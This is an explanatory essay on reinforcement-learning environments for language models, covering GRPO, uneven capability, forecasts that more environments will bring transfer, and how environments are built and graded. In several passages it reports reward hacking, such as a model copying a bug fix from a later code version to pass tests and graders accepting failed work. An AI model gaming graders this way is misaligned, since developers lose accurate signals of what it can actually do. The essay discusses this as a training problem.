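# Scaling reinforcement-learning environments as a remedy for uneven AI capability

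## Training environments and uneven capability

A reinforcement-learning environment is a setting in which a language model practises tasks during training. The model acts, a grader scores the result, and the training algorithm uses the score to update the model. Since late 2024, developers have used such environments to make models far better at mathematics and programming. They have improved less at much other work, and a model can now be expert at one job and poor at another that most people would call easier. One proposed remedy is to build environments for many more kinds of work. How much this would help depends on what a single step of this training changes in a model.

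### One training step, from prompt to weight update

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books to pretrain the base model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A pretrained model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a half-finished program, but pretraining never requires it to get a program to work.

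Reinforcement learning supplies that pressure. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories for the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of repairing a software bug. The prompt describes a fault in a code repository and instructs the model to fix it. The model acts within an environment, which consists of a copy of the repository frozen at one point in its history, an operating system, and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model writes some reasoning, issues a command and receives the output, then repeats this, perhaps for dozens of turns, until it submits its work. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The grader, here a program that runs the repository's tests, then returns 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still pass, and 0 otherwise.

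A score that a program can compute from the outcome in this way is a verifiable reward. For work without a checkable answer, such as an essay, developers can have a second language model grade the attempt against a rubric. Even a test suite can reward cheating. It returns the same 1 if the model copied the repair from a later version of the code that someone forgot to remove, a cheat that one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentions. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task's author wanted.

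The training software runs the same task several times from the same starting point, say eight. The model picks its tokens with some randomness, so the eight rollouts differ. Suppose two pass and six fail. A common way to turn those scores into a change in the model is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The formula for scoring a rollout is short, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning with tools, still uses it unchanged:

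*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

A rollout's advantage, *A*, is how much better or worse its score, *r*, is than those of the other attempts at the same task. With two passes in eight, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and a failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58.

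The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It makes tokens from passing rollouts more probable in the same context and tokens from failing ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Limits on the size of each step keep the model from changing too much in response to eight attempts, which may have passed or failed by luck. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, which is crude. If an attempt found the faulty line but botched the edit, the update discourages the whole attempt, including the steps that found the line. Those useful steps become more probable only over many rollouts, because they appear more often in attempts that pass.

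| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the task. When results are mixed, a rare success has a large effect on the update. This is partly because the calculation divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the update on tasks that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, mentions biases in the advantage calculation as one of the trade-offs.

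The same book explains that developers often run GRPO with many more attempts per prompt than older methods needed because GRPO scores each attempt only relative to the others in its group. If the model's true pass rate (the share of its rollouts that the grader accepts) on a hard task is 2.5%, a group of eight will contain no successes about 82% of the time, and the computing power used on that group is wasted. With 64 attempts the figure falls to about 20%, and with 128 to about 4%. Consistent with this, several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 tries.

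So this kind of training strengthens what a model already does some of the time. DeepSeek similarly says that pretraining on a great deal of mathematics and code lets the model produce plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning picks out the good ones. This limits the model less than it may seem to, because as the model improves on easier tasks, it starts to occasionally pass some that it had always failed, and it can then learn from those too.

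In the bug example, the environment is the repository with its tools, and the task is a single objective, consisting of a prompt and a grader. The difference is clearer in a simulated spreadsheet program, which can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds just one. Definitions of both terms vary, though. In older reinforcement-learning theory, the reward rule belongs to the environment and a task is merely a starting state. Lee (2026), in *The Training Grounds*, counts the collection of tasks, the software around the model and the reward function as parts of the environment. Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026), in *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, built the same environments in six software frameworks and found no shared definition. Some frameworks treat an environment as just a reward function, while others include a whole training pipeline.

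Published counts of training environments are hard to compare. Kolavi and colleagues compare the roughly 20 general-domain tasks used to train Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the 20,000 parallel environments used to train Qwen3-Coder. But 20,000 is the number of environments running at once, and they may not differ much in kind.

### The start in mathematics and code

Barber and Denain date the current wave to o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 after training it on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. It was the first prominent reasoning model, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before answering. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions, and that its results kept improving as the company used more computing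 power for reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek followed in January 2025 and published its recipe. It trained a first version, R1-Zero, directly from the base model, skipping the usual step of training on solutions worked out by people. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to following the required format. A program compared mathematical answers with the known result, and a compiler ran the code against test cases. Training used 16 attempts per question and 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

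Mathematics and code came first because grading there is easy and exact. DeepSeek avoided using a trained model to grade reasoning problems because it had observed that long training runs led to reward hacking. The focus on mathematics and code led to uneven capability. The page for Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* acknowledges that o1 was better at mathematics than at essay writing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was also limited at writing and answering open-ended questions.

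DeepSeek built the released model, R1, in stages and tested it after each one, which shows where the gains fell. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. Two benchmarks of general helpfulness changed little on balance during that stage, as AlpacaEval rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and ArenaHard fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage added general requests, graded by a trained model. AlpacaEval then rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The ArenaHard gain should be discounted somewhat, because DeepSeek had trained the grader on comparisons made with ArenaHard's own prompt format. The small AIME gain may also reflect the fact that mathematics had already had most of its training by then. Still, in both stages the large gains came in the kind of work that the stage had added or concentrated on.

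The weaknesses DeepSeek listed in R1 included software engineering and tool use. Software engineering tasks took so long to grade that the company did little large-scale reinforcement learning on them, and R1 was not much better at them than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek expected to close this gap in the next version by building an environment for tool use, which it considered not hard to do. By December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling training on verifiable rewards the new major stage in making language models, in a review of the year quoted by Willison (2025).

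### Uneven capability and coverage

An AI system has uneven capability when it performs well on some tasks but poorly on others that people find no harder. Many writers call this jaggedness, and VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* credits the phrase "jagged frontier" to the researcher Ethan Mollick.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the best-known recent example of uneven capability. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, a gold medal, at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the top model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, got 50.1% of them right, against 90.1% for people. The two results may come from different models, which weakens the contrast a little. halfbuilt, a website summarising the report, attributes the score of about 50% to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and gives 8.9% for Anthropic's Claude. The gap has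 also narrowed, as the best model scored 13.3% when The Decoder covered ClockBench's first results.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, is a clearer example of uneven capability. Its launch page claims major advances in mathematics and presents two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark in which a model must go through a client's records and produce reliable tax work, it passed 4.8% of attempts, and the best model from any company passed 10.8%. Many people who prepare taxes competently could not prove results like these about primes. However, an attempt on the benchmark passes only if it meets 95% of the marking scheme, so a failed return may be mostly right. Surge also has an interest in showing where models fall short, because it sells training environments.

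In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Dubach quotes Karpathy marvelling that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 can restructure a 100,000-line program, yet recommends walking to a car wash 50 metres away, which would leave the car at home. The example is weak evidence, since one bad answer does not show how often the model gives it.

People often confuse unreliability with unevenness. A model is unreliable if it passes a task on some attempts and fails it on others, and uneven if it does well on some tasks and poorly on others. VentureBeat conflates the two when it presents the finding that AI agents fail about one attempt in three as an example of the jagged frontier. Stanford HAI reports a success rate of 66.3% on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks. A model could get a score like that by passing every task two times in three, which would make it unreliable but perfectly even. It could also always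 pass the same two-thirds of the tasks and never pass the rest, which would make it reliable but very uneven. Only repeated attempts at each task can distinguish these cases. A training step acts directly on unreliability, because it takes a task that the model passes two times in eight and makes passes more frequent. Its effect on tasks outside the training set is a separate question.

Low average capability is also distinct from uneven capability. A model that scores 30% on every kind of work is weak but even. One that scores 95% on half of them and 25% on the other half averages 60%, twice the first model's average, but is far more uneven. Progress can therefore raise the average and widen the spread at the same time, roughly as R1's reasoning stage did.

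Coverage is the share of the kinds of work a model will encounter that its training included. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning covered competition mathematics, competition programming and logic puzzles, but almost no office work. Coverage is hard to measure because there is no agreed list of kinds of work, and their number depends on how finely they are divided. "Tax" might be one kind, or each country's rules for each sort of client might be a separate kind. Counting environments doesn't measure coverage either, since a thousand code repositories may add less of it than one simulated accounting program. The term is still useful because the case for more environments rests on the suspicion that models are uneven where coverage is thin. Karpathy's version, as Dubach summarizes it, is that work a program can check attracts environments and so improves fastest.

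Before language models existed, AI developers already tried to fix gaps in capability by adding what was missing. In the 1970s and 1980s, the builders of expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from if-then rules, interviewed specialists and encoded what they knew. When a program failed on a case, they wrote another rule. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, tried to do the same for common sense. With language models, the remedy became more text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on some 300 billion tokens, and DeepSeek used about fifty times as many for the base model under R1. Now the remedy is more environments. Kolavi and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen team attributes most of Qwen3.5's post-training gains over Qwen3 to "extensive scaling of virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". Most of the text already existed because people had written it for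 other purposes. Environments are more like the rules in an expert system, because someone has to build them, and usually someone has to pay for that work.

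## The argument that more environments will even out capability

Developers may hope that more environments will even out capability in either of two ways. The gap-filling claim is that each environment fixes the weakness it was built to address. For example, a model that makes mistakes on tax returns would practise in a simulated tax office until it stopped making them. The broad-transfer claim is that enough varied environments produce skills that carry over to tasks no environment covered, which researchers call transfer. The same model might then get better at tax returns by practising on insurance claims, spreadsheets and software bugs, since all these tasks require close reading and careful checking.

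Both claims support building more environments, so they are easy to confuse, but they imply building different ones. If only gap-filling works, a developer should list the model's weaknesses and build environments for each, and the list will grow whenever a new program or tax rule appears. If transfer is broad, an environment unlike any the developer already has may help more than a fifth accounting simulator, and at some point the model will handle new work without an environment built for it.

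DeepSeek made the gap-filling claim on a small scale when it expected an environment for tool use to cure R1's inability to use tools. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), writing for Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, make the broad-transfer claim in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They expect varied training to produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes the same side. In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why companies were building environments to teach models Slack or a particular programming interface. He answered that "the goal is not to teach the model every possible skill". He was speaking only for Anthropic, and the companies Patel had in mind may well be filling gaps. Alibaba's Qwen team, which scaled up virtually every environment it could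 conceive of, could have wanted either result.

### Four premises

The case for more environments rests on four premises, and the two claims depend on them to different degrees.

| Premise | Gap-filling claim | Broad-transfer claim | What would refute the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills grow where there is reward | Needs it | Needs it | A model passes some attempts in a well-graded environment, trains there, and gets no better at new tasks of the same kind |
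| Weak spots mark missing environments | Needs it for every important weakness | Needs only that practice of some sort can cure the weakness | Weaknesses persist after developers have built good environments for them |
| Varied environments produce transfer beyond themselves | Does not need it | Fails without it | Developers add varied environments, and results in environments held out of training stay flat |
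| Developers can build enough environments | Needs one for each important kind of work | Needs enough variety | Important work resists every attempt to grade it, or variety runs out before skills carry over |

Each stage of DeepSeek's R1 training mainly improved the skills it concentrated on, which supports the idea that skills improve where they are rewarded. But for rewards to help, the model must already pass some attempts, and the grader must reward the right thing. DeepSeek's grader failed to do so when it was a model trained to score helpfulness. The helpfulness score kept rising during training while the results on competitive programming got worse.

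It is less certain that weak spots indicate missing environments. DeepSeek's own list of R1's faults includes evidence for and against this premise. R1 had little reinforcement learning in software engineering and improved little there, which fits the premise. Language mixing is evidence against it. R1 might reason in English about a question asked in neither English nor Chinese, and DeepSeek suspected the cause was the base model, whose pretraining text was mostly in those two languages. Yet when DeepSeek tested a reward for sticking to one language on a smaller model, the model's language stayed consistent, though its coding got slightly worse. So a weakness can start in pretraining and still be corrected by reinforcement learning. Gap-filling therefore requires only that a suitable environment would cure each weakness, whatever caused it. A model whose vision is too poor to make out the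 hands of a clock would be a harder case, because it would almost never earn a reward.

Only the broad-transfer claim requires that training in varied environments improve performance outside them. The natural test is to train models on increasing numbers of environments and measure their performance in held-out ones, which developers use only for testing. Researchers have begun to run such experiments. Better held-out results would support transfer, but if the gains came mostly on tasks the model already did well, its capability would become more uneven.

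The number of environments needed also depends on the claim. Gap-filling requires one for every important kind of work, including kinds that nobody knows how to grade. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because it could not easily check them. It limited reinforcement learning on writing and similar work to hundreds of steps to avoid reward hacking. Deep Think's Olympiad gold medal, won with written proofs, shows that such gaps can close, whether through better graders or through transfer from problems with checkable answers. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, adds that more work is checkable than one might think, since a developer can grade the components of a job and then their combination. A program could check the arithmetic in a business plan, for example, even if nothing could score the strategy.

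Money may be less of an obstacle than variety. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) roughly calculates that a billion dollars, which it considers a plausible budget for large AI companies, would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. But an environment can be a few hours' work for one engineer, closer to a single task than to a kind of work, and Redwood Research expects builders to produce them in batches of similar ones. A million environments could therefore still leave out most kinds of work.

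### Mechanize's forecast

Barnett and colleagues concede that current training produces brittle skills. Developers fine-tune models on narrow tasks in specialised environments, and performance drops quickly outside the situations covered in training. They compare this with the period before GPT-3, when researchers pretrained a language model on general text and then fine-tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability called few-shot learning, and it often beat the specialised models. Barnett and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to change in the same way once developers train on thousands of diverse environments instead of a small number.

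Training on more environments could replace brittle skills with general ones in two ways. Each environment might slightly improve performance on tasks outside it, so that thousands of small gains add up to broad coverage. Or variety might lead the model to learn general habits, because tricks that work in one environment fail in others. The comparison with GPT-3 suggests that Barnett and colleagues have the second in mind. They report no experiment testing either, so their forecast rests on the analogy.

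The word "moment" in their title also implies a fairly sudden change, which Redwood Research doubts will happen. It argues that AI companies were already acquiring better environments in late 2024 and 2025, and that this drove a good part of the progress people saw. On this view, further improvement in environments helps keep progress on its existing trend and gives no reason to expect a jump above it. I find this persuasive about timing, but it doesn't rule out broad transfer, which could grow gradually.

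To supply environments in such numbers, Barnett and colleagues propose what they call replication training, in which a model must duplicate an existing piece of software from a detailed specification. Suppose the original is a command-line tool that computes an obscure hash, a short code derived from a file. The model writes its own version, the grader runs both programs on the same inputs, and the attempt passes only if the outputs match. The original program supplies the right answer for any input, so nobody has to decide what a good answer looks like. Barnett and colleagues would start with small tools for hashing and encryption and move on to websites, professional software and games.

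The idea is attractive because the internet is already full of software that can serve as raw material, as text did for pretraining. Barnett and colleagues argue that copying a 10,000-line program would exercise abilities that models often lack, such as following long instructions exactly, noticing and fixing earlier mistakes, and continuing to work when they could stop at a merely plausible result. These habits might carry over to other work.

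Barnett and colleagues concede that writing thorough tests takes substantial engineering effort, and that programmers rarely need to copy software exactly, though they sometimes do when a company moves old software to a new system. More importantly, they doubt that replication training will lead to the full automation of labour, and say that even sophisticated coders trained this way may lack competence at high-level management and at planning outside narrow software domains. They present replication training as a step toward a later method. These doubts are hard to reconcile with their hope for abilities that adapt to entirely new tasks, since even thousands of varied replication tasks would all involve software.

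Mechanize earns its money from environments, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply to build them. Two months later the same three people, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), argued again for spending on environments. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, they predicted that AI laboratories would soon prefer fewer, carefully made tasks, at a few thousand dollars each, to large numbers of cheap ones. They reasoned in part that each mass-produced task covers a narrower range of work. The conclusions of both essays would benefit a seller of environments, so their figures deserve checking.

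### How much practice the forecast requires

Barnett and colleagues measure a training set by how long people would take to do every task in it once. They start from R1, which they say DeepSeek trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, the problems would take a person 3 million minutes, or about 5.7 years of nonstop work, which they round to six.

They estimate that R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing work). Matching the pretraining budget of a leading model in mid-2025 would take about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much. If everything else stays in proportion, the training set must also grow a thousandfold, to about 6,000 years of human work. They settle on 10,000 years as the likely order of magnitude. For comparison, they estimate that people would have taken tens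 of thousands of years to write GPT-3's 300 billion tokens.

The 6,000 years are years of 8,766 hours, equal to about 26,000 working years of 2,000 hours. Barnett and colleagues compare their total with large software projects such as Windows Server 2008 and the game GTA V, at around 10,000 years of human effort each. If those are ordinary working years, the training set amounts to two or three such projects.

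The calculation assumes a simple relationship:

*C* = *T* × *p* × *g* × *k* × *f*

Here *C* is the training compute and *T* is the total time a person would need to do the tasks. The model goes through the set *p* times, makes *g* attempts at each task on each pass, and writes *k* tokens for every minute a person would need, using *f* FLOP per token. *T* grows in proportion to *C* only if the other four quantities stay fixed.

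The starting figures are doubtful. DeepSeek's later account gives about 80,000 reasoning problems for reinforcement learning, of which 26,000 were mathematics. At five minutes each, 80,000 problems represent about nine months of work, not six years. The figure of 600,000 matches the number of worked solutions that DeepSeek collected for a separate stage, in which R1 learned by imitation. In fairness to Mechanize, its essay came out before DeepSeek published these details with the peer-reviewed version of its paper, which updated a January 2025 preprint, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

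The compute figure comes from Erdil, who co-wrote the essay. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* explains that Erdil had earlier estimated R1's reinforcement learning at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, with many uncertainties. DeepSeek has since reported using 101,000 hours of chip time to train R1-Zero and 41,000 to train R1. These hours can be converted to FLOP using Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, which reports that pretraining the base model took about 180,000 hours on the same type of chip per trillion tokens. The base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter, so a trillion tokens require about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the combined 142,000 hours come to about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a third of Erdil's figure. The true number is probably lower still, since generating attempts tends to use chips less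 efficiently than pretraining does.

Correcting to a smaller training set lowers the answer, but correcting to a smaller starting budget raises it, because compute must then grow about 3,400-fold to reach 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nine months multiplied by 3,400 is about 2,600 years. That figure assumes five minutes per question. The AIME allows three hours for 15 questions, or 12 minutes each, which would raise the answer to about 6,200 years. Mechanize's estimate therefore still holds as a rough order of magnitude, partly by luck.

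Holding the other quantities fixed is harder to defend, and Barnett and colleagues admit that they have little data on future group sizes or numbers of passes. Erdil and colleagues assume 64 attempts per task in later calculations, while DeepSeek used 16 for R1-Zero. That fourfold increase would cut the required human time from 6,000 years to 1,500. Erdil and colleagues also report that the model's transcript for one task had grown from about 20,000 tokens on an older software benchmark to about 100,000 in leading training work, and they projected 500,000 within a year. Longer transcripts reduce the required human time only if the model writes more for each minute of a person's work, not if the tasks have simply become longer.

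Longer tasks can reduce how much the model learns from each year of practice. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* contrasts pretraining, where the model can learn from every token, with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where it may generate thousands or even millions of tokens before getting any result. Six thousand years could hold about 630 million five-minute problems, or about 315,000 projects of one working month. If the grader returned only pass or fail, the projects would yield 2,000 times fewer scores for each round of attempts. Graders that give partial credit would narrow the difference.

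Even a perfect version of this estimate would not settle the main issue, which is how much practice it takes before skills begin to carry over. The estimate gives only the amount of practice that would use up a certain budget. Human time also doesn't measure variety, since 6,000 years of practice could come from ten kinds of work or from ten thousand.

### Amodei's argument from GPT-1 and GPT-2

Amodei bases his analogy on the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. He told Patel that OpenAI trained GPT-1 on about a billion words from a narrow range of literary text, mostly fan fiction as he remembers it. Researchers found that when such models got better at predicting the fiction, they did not get much better at predicting other kinds of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the models began to generalize. Amodei recalls giving GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices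 and watching it continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression on numbers it had never seen.

He thinks reinforcement learning is repeating this. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks, and he expects generalization to increase as they add more. He calls the distinction between reinforcement learning and pretraining on this point a red herring.

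The comparison does not isolate the effect of breadth, because OpenAI also made the model much bigger, from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 1.5 billion in the largest GPT-2, and trained it on more text. Some of the improvement must have come from size, and it is impossible to tell how much from these two models alone.

GPT-2's success also doesn't distinguish between the two claims. Its training data included news, recipes, reviews and arguments about football. A model that has read news will predict news better than one that has read only novels, even without transfer, so OpenAI may largely have filled the gaps. The house-price example is better evidence, because the model had not seen that list. But web pages contain plenty of tables in which one number rises with another, so the example may have required little transfer.

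Besides history, Amodei cites the behavior of current models. When Patel objected that so much emphasis on checkable work suggested a lack of faith in generalization, Amodei replied that models already generalize substantially from tasks that a program can verify to tasks that it cannot, though he gave no figures. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 podcast with Dario Amodei* supports this claim, with the qualification that skills often work outside the range of training but less well than within it.

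He put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and said his little remaining fundamental uncertainty is about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. If the forecast fails for that reason, models would master everything that can be checked, and many of those skills would carry over to other work, but not completely. Capability would still be uneven, though at a much higher level.

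The choice of GPT-2 also makes the analogy hard to test. GPT-2's new abilities were weak, and Amodei describes its regression as "not great". Supporters can take patchy transfer today as a sign that reinforcement learning has reached its GPT-2 stage, and critics can take it as the limit of the method. These interpretations lead to different expectations only as developers add more varied environments, since supporters must then expect held-out results to keep improving.

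### How far transfer would have to reach

An invented example shows how much depends on transfer. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of work, and a developer builds 300 environments, each for a different kind. If each environment helps only its own kind, 700 kinds, or 70%, stay uncovered. If each environment instead helps ten kinds chosen at random, the chance that one environment misses a given kind is 1 − 10/1,000, or 0.99. The chance that all 300 miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so only about 5% of kinds stay uncovered. Without transfer, the developer would need 950 environments to get that far.

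| Kinds of work each environment helps | Uncovered with 100 environments | Uncovered with 300 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Its own only | 90% | 70% |
| 2 at random | 82% | 55% |
| 5 at random | 61% | 22% |
| 10 at random | 37% | 5% |
| 20 at random | 13% | 0.2% |

A modest difference in reach thus decides whether 300 environments are nearly enough or far too few. However, the example overstates the benefit of transfer in some ways. It counts a kind of work as covered even if the help is tiny. If direct practice raised a model's pass rate by 40 points and help from a single environment elsewhere raised it by 5, a model that started with the same pass rate on every kind of work would end up with gaps of 35 points. Random help is also spread unevenly. With a reach of ten, each kind gets help from three environments on average, but about 8% of kinds get help from six or more and 5% get none.

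The most important assumption is that help is spread at random. Skills seem more likely to carry over to similar work, and developers tend to build environments where grading is easy. Suppose the 1,000 kinds fall into ten fields of 100, the developer puts all 300 environments into three of those fields, and each environment helps ten kinds within its own field. Those three fields are almost completely covered, and the other seven get no help. The uncovered share is 70%, the same as with no transfer. Replication training would come close to this case if its benefits stayed within software.

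## How environments are built, graded and paid for

Adding environments can remedy uneven capability only if developers can get enough of them. How many they can get depends largely on how the environments are built, because a program can produce thousands of tasks in the several hours an expert may need to write one.

### Four ways to make an environment

Work that no program can judge, such as making slides, needs experts to set the grading criteria. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, a developer that wants its model to make better slides may ask a data vendor, a company that sells training material, to build a working copy of PowerPoint. The vendor might then hire management consultants and professional designers to write a rubric.

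凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on the people who do such work, follows Katya (a pseudonym), a former content marketer hired by the vendor Mercor. She joined several hundred contractors who made up questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. A task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

Software repositories already contain both problems and answers, so a program can convert them into tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how this is done for SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks. The pipeline starts with about 450,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers proposed to about 30,000 public repositories. It keeps those that the repository's owners accepted, that describe the problem adequately and that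 add or change tests. A language model then reads the installation files and writes instructions for setting up the program as it was at the time. Finally, the pipeline runs the tests with and without the original programmer's fix. A task is valid only if at least one test fails before the fix, every test that failed passes after it, and no other test breaks. Of the 450,000 pull requests, 21,336 pass all these checks, just under 5%.

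Kourabi and Patel expect AI laboratories to run similar pipelines. They report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, a public code-hosting site. Private code is in such demand that vendors spend huge sums on companies' repositories, ChinaTalk reports. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers have acquired defunct start-ups to get their code.

A program can also generate problems from scratch, along with their answers. For example, it can create a year of invoices, record one of them as paid twice, ask the model to find the duplicate payment and check the reply against the stored answer. SWE-smith, another system that Kourabi and Patel describe, applies this idea to code. One of its methods edits a working program by fixed rules, such as deleting a loop, and keeps the edit if it breaks at least one test. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic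 Experience Collection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RandomWorld, in which a program generates the tools that the model must learn to use. The invoice generator could produce a million tasks overnight, but they would all be the same kind of work.

Finally, a language model can write the environment. In EnvGen, which Huang and colleagues also cover, the model generates new simulated worlds in rounds and concentrates on the learner's weak skills, which automates gap-filling on a small scale. A model can also write the grader. Kourabi and Patel mention a start-up, the LLM Data Company, that has models write rubrics, although people still wrote most rubrics in January 2026. A model that misunderstands a job may make the same mistake in both the task and the grader, and then nothing in the environment exposes it. Huang and colleagues find that most methods for adapting tasks to the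 learner either work only where answers are checkable or need people to vet the results.

| Method | Source of the right answer | Cost of one more task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired experts | An expert's solution or rubric | Hundreds or thousands of dollars | Hours of skilled work per task |
| Converted repositories | The original programmer's fix and tests | Low once the pipeline runs | Covers only software that has good tests |
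| Problem-generating programs | The program itself | Almost nothing | Covers only work with rules that someone can write down |
| Language models | A model's code or rubric | Low, plus checking | Errors in the grader are hard to notice |

### What makes a task useful

Because the model learns only from tasks with mixed results, builders have to match task difficulty to the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%. At a true pass rate of *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* rollouts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a pass rate of 2% and 64 rollouts, that is about 73%.

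| True pass rate | At least one success in 8 rollouts | In 64 | In 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 12% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | 99.9% |

If no attempt passes, the task may be too hard for the model, or impossible because a file is missing or the grader checks for the wrong answer. One founder of an environment start-up therefore wanted a second person to solve such tasks without seeing the solution before accepting them. Another interviewee suggested training on a mixture of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, so that harder ones are ready when the model improves.

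At the other end, a developer might discard a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%, probably because the model has at most 30 percentage points left to gain on it and harder tasks offer more room. The task would still produce updates. Under GRPO, the average size of the advantage across a group is 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the group's pass rate. This is 0.92 at 70% and only 0.28 at 2%, so the easier task still changes the model more.

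A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it, so each better model makes more of the old tasks too easy to be useful. ChinaTalk reports that environments lose value as models improve, while Kourabi and Patel describe copies of websites as a one-time purchase that developers reuse for later models. Both can be right, because a builder can write harder tasks for an old copy. Developers still need a continuing supply of new tasks, so whether there are "enough environments" depends partly on how fast builders can produce them.

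Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. A grader that occasionally accepts failed work does far more damage on hard tasks than on easy ones. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts. If the model solves the task half the time, about 2% of the attempts the grader accepts are failures. If the model solves it 2% of the time, about half are failures, because real and false successes each make up about 2% of all attempts. Training then makes whatever produced the false successes more common. This makes a model's weaknesses harder to fix, since the tasks it most needs to practise are the ones it rarely passes.

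One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to check a grader against reward hacking. Reward hacking remained a top priority even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A grader that can't be hacked may still fail to distinguish good work from poor work. A researcher at a smaller laboratory pointed out that many code fixes may pass a repository's tests while only some are well engineered, and a grader that runs only the tests gives every passing fix the same score.

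Lack of realism is the other common complaint. Many builders have a language model write a copy of a website and do little to review it, and one laboratory researcher said this produces many buggy, useless environments. Environments that are too tidy also cause problems. Huang and colleagues explain that earlier work on computer use often relied on fixed screenshots, which left models prone to fail when a pop-up window appeared or two buttons looked similar.

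More realistic environments usually cost more. Connecting the model to real services is expensive, and the services sometimes fail. Having another language model invent the services' replies is cheap but less faithful. Huang and colleagues describe a compromise in which the model works with a saved copy of a real database. Builders can also combine programs. In an example from Kourabi and Patel, a model is coding a feature when a message arrives in a copy of the workplace chat program Slack, asking for a change.

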